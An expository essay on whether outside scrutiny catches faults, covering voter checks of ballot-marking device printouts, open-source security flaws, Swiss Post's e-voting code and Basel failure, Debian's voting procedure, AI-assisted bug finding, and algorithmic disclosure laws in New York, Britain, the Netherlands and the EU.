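Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, argue that such studies fail to separate people who don't look from people who look but miss the error. In their mock election in Houston, only 25 of 108 people examined the altered printout, but 19 of those 25 noticed something wrong. Reminders raised the share of people who looked from 2% to 44%. Kortum and colleagues concluded that voters can find errors but mostly don't try, so officials should concentrate on getting them to look.

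The Ann Arbor results suggest that conclusion is too optimistic. In the group without encouragement, about 36 people looked at their ballots, but only six reported the error to a poll worker. When poll workers said that the paper was the official record, 23 of 25 people looked, but only four reported it. A two-second glance is too short to check 13 races, which explains part of the difference. The Houston task was also easier, because everyone had a list of candidates to compare with the printout, and some ballots had errors in 40% of their races. Persuading people to look may therefore achieve little if they have nothing to compare the ballot with.

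Kortum and colleagues expect more people to check in a real election, where the result matters to them. In Estonia in 2024, nearly 10% of people who voted online made a different kind of check, using a phone to see which vote had reached the election server. An Estonian ballot contains a single choice, so anyone who checks is unlikely to miss a change.

### Are a few vigilant people enough?

One reply to these low rates is that most people don't need to check as long as somebody does. Economists who study contracts call this the informed-minority hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a minority of buyers who care about the terms can stop sellers in a competitive market from imposing bad ones on everyone, because sellers don't want to lose their business. Kortum and colleagues cite a similar argument about elections by the computer scientist Dan Wallach. One voter who catches a machine printing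 the wrong choice can alert officials, who can then withdraw the machine and examine it.

The arithmetic looks encouraging. Suppose a machine alters k ballots, and each affected voter independently has a probability p of noticing and reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At the Ann Arbor rate of 6.6%, the chance of catching the fraud is about 49% if ten ballots are altered and 99.9% if 100 are. Even very careless voters would almost certainly catch any fraud large enough to matter.

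The minority of software shoppers who open the licence seems too small to influence sellers. If one or two shoppers in 1,000 open it and all of them refuse to buy, the seller loses at most 0.2% of its sales. Bakos and colleagues therefore doubt that informed buyers discipline software sellers, though theorists and courts have relied on the idea.

In an election, somebody will probably notice, but officials may not recognise the complaints as a sign of fraud. Bernhard and colleagues worked out how many complaints a successful attack would cause. Take an election with a million voters, all using ballot-marking devices, in which the false winner finishes 0.5% ahead, or 5,000 votes:

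1. Moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two, so the attacker has to move 2,500 votes.
2. Since 6.6% of the affected voters notice and get a corrected ballot, the attacker has to alter about 2,677 ballots to end up with 2,500 false ones.
3. About 177 people complain, which is fewer than one voter in 5,000.

At least one voter will almost certainly notice this attack. But if each polling place has 1,000 voters and the attack is spread evenly, more than four-fifths of polling places will receive no complaint, and most of the others will receive just one. A poll worker who hears a single voter say that the machine printed the wrong name will reasonably suspect that the voter touched the wrong name, and the voter usually can't prove otherwise.

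Voters who notice an error on their ballot may suspect that they made it themselves. In Ann Arbor, 44 people wrote in the exit survey that something had changed on their ballot, and five of them added that it might have been their own mistake. Some voters may never complain, or may not know how. Three participants worried that they wouldn't know what to do about a wrong printout in a real election.

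If officials responded to every complaint, anyone could disrupt an election by recruiting people to make false ones. If they wait for more complaints, voters have to be far more vigilant. Bernhard and colleagues calculated that, with a 0.5% margin, more than 80% of affected voters would have to catch the error before complaints reached 1% of all voters, a level that might justify holding the election again. More than 29% would have to catch it for complaints to reach even 0.1%, which might justify an investigation.

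The same number of complaints stands out much more in a smaller group. Most Maryland voters mark paper ballots by hand, and only 1.8% used the devices at the time of the study. To overturn a 0.5% statewide margin, an attacker would have to alter about 15% of the ballots printed on the devices. If 6.7% of the affected voters caught the error, almost exactly the rate in Ann Arbor, complaints would reach 1% of device users. The same level of attention could therefore protect an election in Maryland but not in Georgia, which adopted the devices for voters statewide.

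The calculation also assumes that every altered ballot has the same chance of being spotted, but an attacker can avoid the people most likely to check. In Ann Arbor, 19% of people who had voted before caught the error, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. Errors were also easier to notice for voters who chose one party throughout, because a candidate from another party stood out. Malicious software could leave their ballots alone and alter those of people who had mixed parties or skipped races. It could also target people who used large text or an audio ballot because they had difficulty seeing. Voters who checked carefully would then find no errors and might reassure everyone else.

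In the playground vote, every parent who took part could have checked their own form without detecting the paving contractor's forgeries. For these parents, p and the chance of discovery were both zero, however many forms the contractor added.

Informed people may also not want to protect others, as the Boston parents showed. An informed minority of buyers helps everyone only if the seller has to offer everyone the same improved terms. In school assignment, however, a family that uses the rule to its advantage gains a place that another child might have had.

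Kortum and colleagues suggest having trained teams do some of the checking by casting scripted votes on randomly chosen machines during the election. If a printout differed from the script, officials could attribute the error to the machine rather than the voter. Malicious software might detect the testers by how quickly they voted, so the teams would have to imitate the pace and choices of real voters. Bernhard and colleagues are more sceptical, citing earlier research that such tests cannot reliably rule out an attack.

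The informed-minority argument is much stronger when one person can check on everyone's behalf. FairVote's recount in Oakland tested the handling of about 26,000 ballots, while a voter who inspects her own printout learns about only one.

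## When the code is open, who examines it?

Supporters of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, also expect a few careful readers to protect everyone else. In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system.

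In a longer and more careful version, Raymond argued that with enough testers and co-developers, almost every problem will come to light quickly and the fix will be obvious to somebody. This makes sense for a bug that crashes a program, because users can't miss it. But a security flaw may have no visible effect until somebody exploits it, and a wrong vote count may look exactly like a right one, so somebody has to go looking for these faults.

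### Three flaws in widely used code

Three of the best-known flaws in open-source software lasted for very different lengths of time:

| Flaw | Time in public code | Found by | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | About two years and three months | Neel Mehta of Google and, separately, engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon | Mehta read the code; Codenomicon was testing its own security tools |
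| Log4Shell | About eight years | Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud | Security research; the exact method is unclear |
| xz backdoor | About five weeks | Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer | He noticed that logins were slow |

Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt their connections. It let strangers read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords. A contributor submitted the faulty code at the end of 2011, and the OpenSSL developer who reviewed it missed the error. The mistake became public in April 2014.

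Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, which thousands of programs use to record their activity. It came from a feature that volunteers added in 2013, which worked as intended but also let strangers run commands on other people's servers. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2022 that a security review might have caught the problem at the start, but the volunteers had no resources for one.

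Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing to xz, a file-compression tool with one overworked volunteer maintainer, and became a maintainer too. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker access to many Linux servers. Andres Freund found it by accident while testing database software. He noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should and traced the delay to xz. By then, the affected version had reached mainly test releases of Linux.

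Reading the public code would probably not have exposed the backdoor, because Jia Tan had disguised part of it as test data and put another necessary part only in the packaged download. But once Freund noticed a symptom, he could examine the software in detail without asking anyone's permission.

### How long flaws survive

Famous cases may be unusual. In a 2022 USENIX Security paper, Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues measured how long security flaws last in large open-source projects. Flaws lasted about four years on average, ranging from about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL.

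The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means that a flaw's chance of being found in the next year hardly depends on how long it has already been there. If the average lifetime is four years, the share of flaws still in the code after *t* years is:

e^(−t/4)

About 78% of flaws would survive the first year, half would last nearly three years, and 8% would last ten. These figures include only flaws that somebody eventually found and fixed.

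One reason for such long lifetimes is that popular software can have very few maintainers. When Heartbleed became public, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. In a 2022 census of widely used open-source software, the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers found that a single developer had written more than 80% of the code in nearly a quarter of the leading projects they examined.

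More contributors don't necessarily make code safer. In a 2009 study of a version of the Linux kernel, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a security flaw as other files. Complicated files probably attract both more developers and more mistakes, so this doesn't show that the extra developers caused the flaws. They also counted people who changed the code, while Raymond's claim depends at least as much on people who examine it.

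### Switzerland publishes its voting software

The best evidence that publishing election code can help comes from Switzerland. In early 2019, four Swiss cantons were using an internet voting system from Swiss Post, the national postal service. Swiss Post wanted to introduce a new version, built by the Spanish company Scytl, that would let people verify the whole count. Swiss law required it to publish the new version's code, which it did on 7 February.

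The code had already passed certification. On 22 February Scytl (2019) said that outside cryptographers had examined its protocols and that nobody had found a vulnerability in them. The company said most of the online criticism came from people misunderstanding very advanced mathematics.

Eighteen days later, the government announced that researchers had found a significant flaw, in the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019). The flaw concerned the way the system hid who had cast each vote:

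1. Each vote arrived in encrypted form.
2. Before anyone decrypted the votes, servers shuffled them and encrypted them again, so that nobody could connect a decrypted vote with a voter.
3. After this, every encrypted vote looked different. Nobody could compare the lists directly to check that the same votes had come out.
4. Each server therefore had to supply a mathematical proof that it hadn't changed any votes.

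The proof required a server to commit to certain numbers without revealing them or being able to change them later. But Scytl's code didn't make the server show that it had safely chosen the values used to lock them in. A dishonest server could choose values that let it change the numbers later, alter votes, and still produce a proof that passed the check.

The University of Melbourne's *Researchers find trapdoor in SwissVote election system* explains that only an insider who ran or implemented the system could have exploited the trapdoor. The flaw was still serious because the proofs were meant to remove the need to trust insiders. Internet voting has no paper ballots to recount, so the system's software independence depended on these proofs.

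The researchers were Sarah Jamie Lewis, of the Canadian non-profit Open Privacy, and the cryptographers Vanessa Teague, of the University of Melbourne, and Olivier Pereira, of UCLouvain in Belgium. The cryptographers Rolf Haenni and Thomas Haines independently found the same flaw. All five had far more relevant knowledge than an ordinary voter or programmer.

Lewis, Teague and Pereira saw no evidence that anyone had planted the flaw. They thought the errors looked like the work of well-meaning people who had not fully understood a difficult protocol. But Teague added that a saboteur would do best to choose a flaw that could pass for an accident.

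### A dispute over who could look

Anyone using Swiss Post's official copy first had to accept an access agreement. Scytl said that hundreds of people had done so and that it would answer only comments made through the official channel. It argued that nobody could guarantee that unofficial copies were authentic, so a fault found in one might not exist in the real system.

Lewis, Teague and Pereira refused to sign the terms and worked from a leaked copy of the code. Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System* describes the terms as non-disclosure agreements and says working outside them let the team publish "without the risk of being silenced". Scytl's concern about the copy's authenticity was reasonable but did not matter here, because the company soon confirmed the flaws.

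The case is therefore a slightly awkward success for official publication. The law got the code released, but the people who made the best-known discovery rejected the terms on which Swiss Post offered it. Swiss Post still paid a bounty, of which Open Privacy received 2,500 francs.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery at first said that the flaw in the new version did not affect the system already in use. The researchers then found a fault in another set of proofs. Lewis's *Evoting security research* lists a follow-up paper showing that this fault could also undermine individual verifiability, which lets voters check that the system has recorded their choices correctly. The system already in use had this feature. According to the Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*, that system was unavailable for the national vote on 19 May.

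In June the Swiss government delayed plans to make internet voting a regular option, citing the researchers' disclosures. Swiss Post then decided not to offer its system for the federal elections in October. The Swiss publication requirement also exposed a problem in the Australian state of New South Wales, which used a Scytl system too and had to install an emergency patch during an election.

The Chancellery also announced a review of its certification and authorisation procedures, and hired outside experts to examine the older system. The experts included Teague, Pereira and Haenni, who had found the flaw before they had any official role.

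Outsiders found the flaw within five weeks of the code's publication, after certification and private reviews had missed it. This is strong evidence that the earlier checks were inadequate, though better private checks might have found the flaw without publication. Publication also attracted the right specialists, which is probably easier for a national voting system than for a small organisation's membership software.

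### Paying people to look

Internet voting resumed on a trial basis in 2023. Swiss Post now pays people who report genuine faults, and the law requires it to hold public tests. *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026) gives Swiss Post's account of the latest test, which ran from 6 to 24 July on a copy of the real system.

Swiss Post received 85 reports, confirmed six and paid about 38,000 francs. It rated four of the confirmed findings low in severity, one medium, one high and none critical. The high-severity fault could have made the voting server unavailable but could not have affected votes already cast.

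The test received connections from 5,479 internet addresses, more than twice as many as in 2025. How many people made a serious attempt is unclear, because one person can use several addresses and many visitors may only have had a quick look. Swiss Post gave 20 selected testers extra access so they could examine the system in more detail, and that may be a better guide to how many people it expected to examine it closely.

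Such a test is good at finding weaknesses in a running system, but it might have missed the 2019 flaw, which didn't help anyone break in. Finding that flaw took people who could compare the code with the mathematics behind it.

Payment may keep skilled people interested after the initial attention fades. The person with the best record in Swiss Post's bounty programme writes the security blog Reversemode and has studied the system for years. One of the faults the researcher reported in 2022 involved the USB sticks officials use to carry data between parts of the system. Swiss Post fixed it, but USB sticks caused a different problem four years later.

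### What open code could not prevent in Basel

On 8 March 2026, Switzerland held a national vote on four questions. In the canton of Basel-Stadt, 2,048 people, mostly Swiss citizens living abroad, had voted online. Their encrypted votes had arrived safely, but officials could not decrypt them. A government spokesman told Swissinfo that officials had tried three USB sticks with the correct code and none had worked (*E-voting debacle in Basel*, 2026).

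The canton had warned the Federal Chancellery three days before the vote. Some people asked to vote another way when they heard, but it was too late. Christine D'Souza, a former Basel politician who lives just over the border in France, stood outside the city hall with a sign saying that her vote didn't count. The Chancellery agreed that the failure violated voters' political rights. The failure did not change any of the four results, because none was close.

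Swiss Post's software had apparently worked as designed. The sticks belonged to the canton and held something that officials needed to decrypt the votes. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* uses the public code and specification to work out what this probably was. People had been able to vote, so the earlier stages must have worked, and the missing item had to be one that officials create during set-up and don't need again until the count. The best match was the electoral board members' passwords, from which the software derives the decryption key.

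Open code therefore let an outsider narrow down what had gone wrong without the canton's help, but it could not show why the sticks had failed. Reversemode suspects sabotage because three secure sticks are very unlikely to break at the same moment by chance. If each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, all three would fail together once in a billion times. But the failures may not have been independent. If officials bought the sticks together, set them up on the same day and stored them in the same place, a single mistake or defect could have affected all three.

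Prosecutors opened a criminal case after police specialists found signs that, in their words, "give rise to an initial suspicion of electoral fraud", according to Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted*. Such a suspicion justifies an investigation but is far short of proof. The canton attributed the fault to the USB hardware and also commissioned an outside analysis. The Canton of Neuchâtel's September review, *Incident de Bale Ville examen des processus et definition de mesures* (2026), records both inquiries and the canton's explanation, but does not settle whether there was sabotage.

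At first, people disputed basic facts that nobody could check by reading source code. A member of the Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt, the cantonal parliament, asked the canton's government in writing whether one stick had failed or several, how officials had stored them, and whether there was a backup.

Basel-Stadt suspended its trials until the end of 2026, but internet voting continued elsewhere. The Chancellery asked every canton using internet voting to re-examine its own procedures. Inside IT's *Genf will E-Voting-Versuche wieder aufnehmen* (2026) reports that by November five cantons were running trials with Swiss Post's system and Geneva's parliament had voted 78 to 8 to prepare for a return to internet voting.

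Basel's officials stressed that the incident had nothing to do with the voting system. The political scientist Michael Hermann disagreed, arguing that a system has to be secure enough to rule out human error. His standard is probably impossible to meet, but he is right that voters depend on the whole process, and it makes little difference to them whether a vote is lost because of Swiss Post's code or the canton's USB sticks.

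### How Debian lets members check their votes

Open-source projects also have to govern themselves, and some publish their voting procedures as thoroughly as their software. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used version of Linux, has about a thousand voting members, who elect a leader every year and can decide other matters by general resolution. Members rank the options, and an option that beats every other head to head wins. If none does, as among Oakland's three candidates, the project's constitution sets out how to break the cycle.

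The ballots are secret, but members can check them:

1. A member sends in a ballot with a digital signature, which proves who sent it.
2. The voting software replies with a secret alias for that member.
3. After the vote, Debian publishes a tally sheet listing every ballot. Next to each one is a hash, a code calculated from the alias that doesn't reveal the alias itself.
4. The member calculates the same hash, finds it on the sheet and checks the ranking beside it.
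5. Anyone can recompute the result from the whole sheet.

Debian also publishes a list of who voted, so a member who didn't vote but appears on the list can report a false ballot. The parents in the playground example could not do this once the school had removed the names. Debian's procedure is unusually easy to check for both execution errors and forged votes, and its members are unusually capable of checking it.

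The serious problems arose before anyone voted. In 2021 Russ Allbery, a longstanding Debian developer, proposed a reform of the way the project prepared resolutions. The proposal identified several defects:

- Somebody could call a vote while others were still writing alternatives, and so keep those alternatives off the ballot.
- The person who first proposed a resolution had special control over the timing.
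- The rules for adding options were hard to follow.
- The option for rejecting everything else was called "further discussion", which could put off people who wanted to reject the proposals and be done with the subject.

These defects had already worsened several disputes, including one in 2021 over whether Debian should call for Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, to be removed from a leadership position. A tally sheet can show that an option won fairly against the others on the ballot, but it could not have exposed these defects because it doesn't record the options that people were prevented from adding.

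Members approved the reform in January 2022. It set fixed limits for the discussion period, extended that period if someone changed the ballot late, and renamed the default option "none of the above".

Another problem came from publishing too much. Debian used to print members' names next to their votes on general resolutions. During the Stallman dispute, some members said they were uncomfortable voting because everyone would see their rankings. In March 2022 the members voted to make these ballots secret too, while still letting each member check the vote. Debian could improve its procedure fairly easily because the people who noticed the defects could also propose and vote on a remedy.

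### AI makes looking cheaper

Experts have always had limited time to examine code, but AI systems can now do a good deal of this work. In August 2025 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software.

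AI has quickly changed the search for flaws in open code. In January 2026 OpenSSL announced 12 security vulnerabilities, all found by the AI security company AISLE. At least one dated from the 1990s and had survived the years of extra scrutiny that followed Heartbleed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security.

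The effort needed to find flaws has fallen faster than the effort needed to fix them. When Anthropic made its announcement, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities its model had found were still unfixed. This was partly because the work was so recent, but someone, often a volunteer in small projects, also has to confirm each report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else.

False reports make this harder. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, complained in 2025 about receiving many plausible but worthless reports written with AI. Only about 5% of that year's submissions described a real vulnerability, which is about 19 false reports for every real one. Swiss Post received about 13 for every real one in its 2026 test, but it employs a team to deal with them. In January 2026 curl stopped paying for vulnerability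 reports, partly to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

Stenberg didn't object to AI as such. In autumn 2025 a researcher using AI tools sent curl a long list of possible faults, which led to about 50 fixes. The researcher had checked them first, which saved the maintainers much of the work. Projects can probably handle far more reports if whoever runs the AI also confirms the faults and proposes fixes, though a maintainer still has to review every change.

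A fix helps only if people install it. Researchers disclosed a weakness in some American ballot scanners in 2022, but by 2026 several states had not installed the available update. In CITP Blog's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026), Max Springer, who is not a security researcher, describes using AI tools and public records to test the consequences in Georgia. Within a few hours, Springer had reconstructed the order in which people cast 1.5 million ballots in the state's May primary, or 98.9% of those cast in person. In some counties, the order was enough to identify how every voter at the voting centres had voted.

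## Have disclosure laws produced accountability?

Swiss Post published its voting code because the law required it to. That law is a disclosure mandate, meaning a law or binding policy that requires an organisation to publish information about an algorithm it uses. Governments have introduced others for hiring software, welfare checks and social media feeds. Many of these systems score people one at a time instead of combining votes, but as with a published election count, the hope is that outsiders will use the information to catch problems.

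| Mandate | Who must disclose | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, New York City | Employers that use automated hiring tools | A summary of a yearly bias audit, and a notice to applicants |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, UK | Government departments and some other public bodies | A description of each tool |
| Digital Services Act, EU | Online platforms, especially the largest | How feeds select posts, audit reports, an advertising archive and data for researchers |
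| Access-to-documents law, France | Public bodies | The rules behind their main algorithms, and code on request |

### New York's bias audits

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer covered by the law must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how its hiring software treats applicants of different sexes and races, and must post a summary on its website.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8.

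American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the software and still comply. Lawmakers expected the pressure to come from applicants, who could avoid employers with low ratios, and from existing laws against discrimination.

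Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, all 20 could be men.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

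These numbers may not reflect mass disobedience, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other judgements. Two employers could buy identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and an applicant has no formal way to challenge that decision.

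An employer with no audit on its website may therefore have no such software, or may have decided the law doesn't apply to it. It may also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have put the audit where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that have complied but can't tell how many have broken the law. The researchers asked employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

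Some employers seem to have commissioned an audit and not published it. Several auditors said in interviews that some of their clients had done this. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the software.

Publishing an audit can cost an employer more than withholding it. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, while a low published impact ratio could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. The published audits may therefore overrepresent tools with good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule, but auditors said that many of the tools they knew would fail that rule.

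New York City's law on AI hiring tools has changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found employers avoiding the tools altogether, though the city had not yet taken action against anyone. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Applicants benefit only if human recruiters treat them more fairly than the software would, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions.

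### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted by November 2024 and found 116, from 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The city kept no central collection, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the researchers had to save copies as they went.

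In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. A single audit can contain many ratios, some for very small groups, so this doesn't mean that half the tools were discriminatory. But an applicant or regulator who read the audits would have found many results to question.

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves those applicants out of the ratio, so a good ratio was less informative than it looked. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and in a few it was missing for most applicants.

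Suppose another 50 people apply for the job in the first example without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, it would have selected 40 of 150 women, giving a ratio of 0.53. If all 50 were women and the software selected them, the ratio would be 1.2. The published figure of 0.8 is compatible with either. In general, if a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the selection rate lies between:

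s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

On this very cautious assumption, 70% of the testable ratios might really have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%. The true figure is probably closer to 28%, but nobody can calculate it from the audits.

Other audits had little connection with real hiring. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so the audit on a company's website may include few or none of that company's applicants. If there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so it would have shown the tool to be fair regardless of how the tool scored real applicants.

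### When the enforcer doesn't look

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly in response to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called this enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of those calls never reached the department.

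The department had also reviewed the public audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. The department's officials, whose job was to review the audits, hadn't used their own checklist or consulted the city's technology office.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and a research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of the commissioner's priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

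Disclosure helped here by letting the comptroller check the department's work, but the fault it exposed was in the enforcement. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaint to the department when they published, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by 2025. Applicants could not sue under Local Law 144, so even one who found a bad ratio depended on a department that was hard to reach.

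### Public registers in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to describe each tool in a common format, including its purpose, how it works, the data it uses and how staff supervise it. The standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

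Almost nobody used the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in its first few years. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, and the number of records rose from six to 59 in the year to May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The number had reached 125 when the OECD published *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* in 2026.

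The OECD also reports that departments met a target to publish records of all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025. That target left out the many public bodies attached to departments. It also relied on departments to identify their own tools, so a missing record is almost as ambiguous as a missing audit in New York. New York City's list of the AI tools its agencies use has the same weakness, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). Australian government agencies must publish statements about their use of AI, but Region (2026) reports that many are failing to meet their obligations.

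The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022 with about 100 entries, and it had many hundreds by 2025. No general law required entries, so most came from political promises and local initiative. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI and learned of 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. The register also covers simpler algorithms and includes municipalities, so it can grow quickly while most of central government's AI systems remain unlisted.

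It is hard to find a documented case in which someone read an entry in either register, discovered a harm and got it corrected. The best-known recent discoveries and corrections in both countries came about in other ways.

In the Netherlands, the agency that pays student grants, DUO, selected students for fraud checks using their age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. In 2023 journalists found that nearly all the students fighting fraud accusations in court had a migration background. The minister apologised the following year, and the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. In Britain, the Guardian reported in December 2024 that a tool for checking welfare claims picked out people unequally by age, disability and nationality, citing an internal analysis released under freedom of information law.

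A good register entry might not have exposed either problem. DUO's three criteria don't mention ethnicity and seem reasonable for checking whether a student lives away from home. The discrimination arose from applying the criteria and became visible when people compared the students the agency had accused. A register of rules would show this only if it included results by group, which agencies may not collect.

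Registers can still give journalists the name of a system and an idea of which documents to request. Britain's Government Digital Service has evaluated how well its records increase public understanding and trust, according to its page *Working in the open*. The experiments on explained visa decisions suggested that trust is a poor measure of whether anyone has caught a mistake. Members of Parliament have pressed for better compliance, but Glitch's *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights* describes this as only a partial answer to the charity's concerns.

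### Three kinds of openness in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders more information than a register does. It requires platforms to explain their feeds to users, and also to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The explanations are the weakest of these. A platform has to set out the main criteria of its recommendation system in its terms and conditions, where very few people will see them, judging by the software shoppers. A typical explanation might mention the accounts a user follows and the posts they have liked. That would be true of almost any feed, and nobody could use it to check why a particular post appeared.

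The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't use a profile of the user. Users can easily check whether they do. After the campaign group Bits of Freedom sued, a Dutch court ordered Meta in October 2025 to make this option easier to find and to stop undoing users' choice of it.

Independent auditors see much more, because they can demand access to a large platform's internal data and staff. Every year they examine whether the platform is meeting its duties under the Act. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, and may remove confidential information before publishing the report. The first reports came out in late 2024. An audit report can show that a platform has failed to meet a duty, such as assessing the risks of its feed, but an opinion on compliance is not evidence of how the feed affected users.

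Researchers can ask for access to information that is public on the platform, such as posts and view counts, in a form they can analyse. Since 29 October 2025 they have also been able to apply to a national regulator for internal data, if they are studying risks to society and can keep the data secure. They could use internal data to answer some of the questions that published code leaves open, such as how often a platform recommended a certain kind of post.

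Researchers have already exposed a harm using the advertising archives. In April 2024 the research group AI Forensics traced a pro-Russian propaganda campaign through Meta's archive, which the Act had expanded to cover every advertisement in the EU. The campaign's advertisements had reached 38 million accounts in France and Germany, and Meta had recognised fewer than a fifth of the advertisements as political. Later that month the European Commission opened proceedings against Meta that covered deceptive advertising. This is much closer to what supporters of disclosure hope for than anything the New York audits have produced. Skilled outsiders could search and compare individual advertisements in the archive, and a regulator with enforcement powers was paying attention.

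Another of the Act's databases collects platforms' reasons for removing or restricting content. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci analysed 353 million records from the database's first 100 days and found many inconsistencies, the worst of them in X's records. They could compare X's records with its own published reports, much as the Adams campaign in New York compared two vote totals.

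### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches. X's paid blue checkmark deceived users about who was behind an account, its advertising archive was too opaque and unreliable for researchers to use, and the company obstructed researchers' access to public data. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* adds that X had 90 working days to fix the last two.

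X was punished for secrecy even though it was already publishing every Community Notes rating and parts of the code for its main feed. X chose what to release in those cases, but the Act covers information that a company may prefer to withhold, including who paid for an advertisement.

Two of X's three breaches were failures to disclose. The Commission could punish those without showing that X's feed had harmed anyone, which is useful because harm is hard to prove without the missing data. The fine is also evidence that researchers' route to X's data was still not working more than two years after the Act began to apply to X. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had also made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data.

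The Digital Services Act leaves companies much less discretion than Local Law 144 does. The Commission decides which platforms are large enough and publishes a list of them, so a missing report from a listed platform is plainly a breach. New York could get some of the same benefit by requiring every large employer to file a statement about its hiring software, even if only to say that it uses none.

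### How campaigners tested a French benefits score

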